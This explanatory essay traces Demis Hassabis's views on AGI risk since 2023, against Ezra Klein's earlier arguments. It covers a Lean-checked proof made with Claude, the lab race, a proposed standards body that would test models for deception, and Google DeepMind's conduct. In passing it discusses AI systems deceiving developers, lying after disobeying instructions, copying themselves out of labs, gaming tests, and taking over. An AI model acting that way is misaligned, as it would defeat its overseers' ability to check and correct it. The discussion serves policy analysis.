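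Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. It ran to 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A day later, volunteers and developers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proved the right statement, not a slightly different one, and then ran the proof through several independent checking programs. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported separate checks at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors.

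Klein's complaint that chatbots have no regard for truth is much weaker here. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a false claim from Claude couldn't remain in the finished proof. Kohli described the same arrangement at DeepMind. In AlphaEvolve, Google's Gemini language models propose computer programs, an evaluator scores them, and the system builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous best method needed 49. In an earlier version, the evaluator had to identify which of the model's hallucinations were useful, and Kohli said some turned out to be brilliant insights.

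Klein conceded that general systems would beat specialised ones if AGI arrived. He didn't expect them to solve famous scientific problems before then, and few people did in 2023. The choice he posed now looks less stark, because some of the money spent on chatbots also produced a tool for science. Specialised systems are still useful, since the model that beat the official hurricane forecasts learned from weather records rather than text. But general systems now compete seriously with them on problems where answers can be checked reliably.

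They lack the containment that Wiblin and Sparks valued. DeepMind's hurricane model can make a bad forecast, but forecasting is all it does. Claude can also operate computers, and Rubinstein used it this way to run his checks on his university's servers.

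## What has Hassabis said about the risks of AGI?

Hassabis had been warning publicly about AI for at least six months when Klein's episode came out. Time's profile of him, *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023), which is on Klein's reading list, appeared on 12 January, six weeks after ChatGPT's release. Hassabis told the magazine that AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage human civilisation. He rejected Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things", and compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

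On 30 May 2023, Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists him and OpenAI's Sam Altman among the laboratory leaders who signed. The statement is one sentence long and doesn't give a probability or explain how extinction might happen, so someone could sign it and still think extinction very unlikely.

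The day before Klein's episode, Hassabis appeared on The Verge's technology podcast Decoder, in an episode titled *Inside Google's big AI shuffle and how it plans to stay competitive* (2023). That summer, he was warning about careless competition while leading Google's side of it.

### Misuse, loss of control and the race

Hassabis calls AI a dual-purpose technology because bad actors can turn a useful system to harmful ends. Time gave an example from drug design, where researchers found that their AI tool could just as easily design deadly new chemicals. In the early 2024 podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him about spies stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Hassabis said rogue states would have a strong incentive to try. He thought the systems then available were not dangerous but might be in a few years.

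In a July 2026 interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis described current AI-driven cyber risks as "warning shots". He said that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could have the same cyber abilities and pose much worse biological and nuclear threats.

He also worries that people could lose control of a capable system even if nobody means any harm. Patel asked what Hassabis would need to know before he felt comfortable developing a model that might rapidly improve itself. Hassabis said researchers would have to understand these systems much better before he could even list the conditions. He hoped the systems could help by explaining themselves, just as Garry Kasparov could explain chess moves to him that he could not have found himself. Hassabis recognised that this only works if the explanations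 are honest. He called deception a "root node" trait that developers must rule out first, because a system that reveals what it really thinks can help them understand the rest of its behaviour.

Competition makes both dangers worse. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis said the laboratories were in a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose two companies can each release a model now or test it for three more months. Releasing now wins customers if the other company waits and avoids losing them if it doesn't, so both release, even if each would have preferred that both test for longer. Hassabis also sees a race between the United States and China.

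In January 2026, Hassabis appeared at Davos with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in a session that the World Economic Forum later released as a podcast. He said he was sure the technical risks were solvable if the best minds had the time and focus to work on them together, but that they might not get that chance. Even if they succeeded, he said, there would still be hard questions about how to share the new wealth and what would give people meaning and purpose, and the second worried him more.

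An audience member raised what he considered the strongest argument for doom, the Fermi paradox. We see no other civilisations in the galaxy, perhaps because their own technology destroyed them. Hassabis replied that we should then see the AIs that had replaced them, or at least the things they built. He guessed that the hardest step for life was becoming multicellular, which our ancestors did long ago. His reply is a good answer to scenarios where AIs take over and then spread through space, but a weaker one to scenarios where a civilisation used AI to make a plague and left nothing for us to see.

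### Tests, rules and limits on openness

Most of the remedies Hassabis gave Patel were technical. He wanted better tests of whether a system can deceive people or copy its own code out of the laboratory, and secure simulations, or sandboxes, that keep the AI in and hackers out. He also suggested using specialised systems to help scientists analyse what a general one is doing, a use that Klein's description doesn't mention. If a system did something its developers had told it not to do and then lied about it, he said, the developers should "ideally pause" until they understood why.

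DeepMind had given away AlphaFold and its weather model GraphCast, but Hassabis was more cautious about releasing general systems openly. He asked how supporters of open source would stop criminals or rogue states from repurposing them, and said he had not heard a compelling answer. An open release is also hard to undo, because anyone may already have a copy.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed that the United States create a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Laboratories would at first share their most capable models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved effective, developers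 could release a model in the US only if it passed. The rules could cover open and closed models from any country but would exempt less capable ones. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

This is close to what Klein recommended three years earlier. He told 80,000 Hours that "We're going to slow you down" was a weak political position, and that a requirement to meet some standard before release was a stronger one. He also predicted that legislation would follow an accident or a scare. Hassabis told Axios that his own "wake-up call" came in June 2026, when the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company then negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established rules to follow.

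Klein had talked to people who audit AI models and was far from convinced that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them properly. He worried about "audit-washing", in which passing an audit makes people feel safe without good reason. Hassabis proposed revising the tests often, perhaps every quarter, and eventually keeping some of them secret from the laboratories so that developers can't train for them. That would help prevent cheating, but would help less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

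More basically, if sharing a model for testing delays its release, a company that skips the voluntary test gains the same advantage as the defector in Hassabis's prisoners' dilemma. He wants the rules to become compulsory quickly, which would fix this within the US market. But a test before release does little about a model already in use inside the company, where a system able to improve itself would probably first appear.

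### A CERN for AGI

Hassabis would have preferred the slow, shared research effort he described to Abram. He said at Stanford that if he could have waved a magic wand, researchers would have built AGI in a facility "perhaps like a CERN", the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund. There, the best scientists would have criticised each other's ideas and tried to understand each step before taking the next.

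Klein had heard many leading people at AI companies express a similar wish for an international public body to take over as AGI came closer. He didn't think it would happen, because governments were treating AI as a consumer technology and he knew of no precedent for internationalising a technology that was creating so many companies. He thought nuclear weapons were a poor comparison because everyone saw what they could do in 1945, and uranium is hard to get and enrich. He asked whether the United States would bomb Brazil if Brazil wanted to build its own powerful AI system.

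By February 2025, Hassabis had become pessimistic about international agreement. He told Axios (2025) at the Paris AI summit that rules only work if most nations accept them, and that getting them to do so seemed very difficult: "Just look at climate." The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement. When the subject came up at Davos a year later, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, said a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are".

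Klein's conclusion has held up better than his reason for it. A government that freezes a company's models under export controls is no longer treating them as an ordinary consumer product. But this hasn't brought an international laboratory noticeably closer. Klein had foreseen that possibility, warning that national security officials tend to think more about dominating other countries than about risks that everyone shares. Hassabis's July plan starts with one country in the hope that the others will follow, which is much more realistic than the magic wand.

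### Why build it, then?

Hassabis signed a statement about extinction from AI and kept building AI. In 2023 Klein, who didn't single out Hassabis, found it puzzling that many people worried about AI risk worked at AI companies, building the systems that terrified them, while far fewer had moved to Washington to persuade the government to prevent AGI. Those at the companies readily admitted that they couldn't stop the competition. Klein didn't think money was the main reason they stayed. He suspected it was that working on AI is "really cool and fun", while working on regulation is tedious.

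Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning who had signed the same statement, made the point from personal experience in an open letter to AI researchers, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", published on 8 October 2026. He wrote that he had spent years believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a fix in time, until ChatGPT made it impossible to keep believing this.

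Hassabis gave his best reply in the Stanford conversation, a few months before Bengio's letter. He said he would be much more worried about climate change and disease if he didn't think something like AI was on its way. He also said that DeepMind is an important actor but "only one actor". Combined with the prisoners' dilemma, this makes a reasonable argument that if DeepMind stopped, the others would carry on, and the race would lose a participant who takes the risks seriously and has influence with governments.

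The head of every leading laboratory can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. The argument justifies staying only if Hassabis's presence makes the race safer than it would be without him. Bengio's point about motives also applies. Hassabis said at Stanford that he had always planned to spend his life on AI and would have found a way to do so, in academia if necessary. He would have wanted to believe his argument in any case, though that doesn't make it wrong.

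At the end of the Davos session, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI takes longer. "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world," Hassabis said, and she replied that he and Amodei could do something about it. Amodei had already said that he wasn't slowing down because China was building the same technology and nobody could enforce a deal. He was very confident that he and Hassabis could reach an agreement if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China. He said only the two of them would need to agree, but that leaves out at least OpenAI and Meta.

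### What has changed since 2023?

Hassabis's forecasts of when AGI will arrive have changed less than his tone. In 2010, DeepMind's founders thought of AGI as a 20-year project, which implied a date of 2030.

| Date | Occasion | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Interview with Dwarkesh Patel | Would not be surprised by AGI-like systems within a decade |
| January 2026 | Davos session with Amodei | Keeps to his 2025 forecast of a 50% chance by the end of the decade |
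| May 2026 | Stanford conversation | Around 2030, give or take a year |
| July 2026 | Essay on regulation | "Probably only a few short years away" |

Hassabis's central estimate for AGI has stayed at about 2030, but he seems to have become more confident in it. In January he gave even odds that AGI would arrive by then, and also spoke of "five to 10 years". Taken literally, the range he gave in May makes a date after 2031 unlikely. He explained that AI agents had become really useful that year and several developments had come sooner than he expected.

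His list of missing pieces has also changed. In early 2024 he told Patel that language models needed a memory for earlier conversations, as well as planning and search like that in DeepMind's game-playing systems. Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy* quotes him as saying that continual learning, which means learning from new experience after the original training, "has not been cracked yet". At Davos he added world models, which let a system predict how its surroundings will behave, and the ability to come up with a new hypothesis instead of solving a problem someone else has posed.

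He thought AI that improves itself might make some of these breakthroughs unnecessary. Self-improvement could work well in coding and mathematics, where a system can check its answers quickly. In chemistry or physics it may have to wait for experiments, and in robotics for hardware. Amodei, who expects AGI sooner, said their disagreement came mainly from different views of how fast AI will take over coding and then AI research.

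Continual learning would also make Hassabis's standards body less effective. Klein asked in 2023 how anyone could audit a system that keeps learning after its release. A model that passes the body's tests in March could have new abilities by June, so the body would have to keep testing it for as long as people used it.

### What has Google DeepMind done?

Patel asked whether DeepMind would publish a policy like its rivals', under which a company stops developing or releasing a model that reaches certain abilities before the right safeguards are in place. Hassabis said the company had internal safety councils and would publish something similar that year. DeepMind kept that promise on 17 May 2024 with *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which set out its approach to analysing and reducing the risks of future models. Outsiders can hold the company to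 a published policy, but it is still a company's promise about its own conduct. Hassabis later called for an outside body, which suggests that he doesn't think such promises are enough.

Another commitment that has lapsed dates from Google's purchase of DeepMind, when Hassabis got a pledge that nobody would use its AI for military or weapons purposes. By 2025 that pledge no longer existed, and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel, according to Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. The magazine asked him whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI. The episode shows that a founder's agreement with a parent company may offer little protection after ten years.

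Google DeepMind has not slowed down either. In the same Davos session where he wished for a slower pace, Hassabis described bringing back the intensity of a start-up and getting used to "shipping our models more and more quickly" into Google's products. This fits his argument that a company that slows down alone loses ground, but it means that his preference for caution has had little visible effect on the laboratory's speed.

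Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, three weeks after he published his plan. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported his memo to staff, in which he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture and influence what came next. He may now have more time to argue for a slowdown, though he has less power to order one. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work". Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the lab, promised that its mission to build AI responsibly would not change, and also called for "absolute intention and velocity". At the time, Google's next Gemini model was months late and several top researchers had left for competitors.
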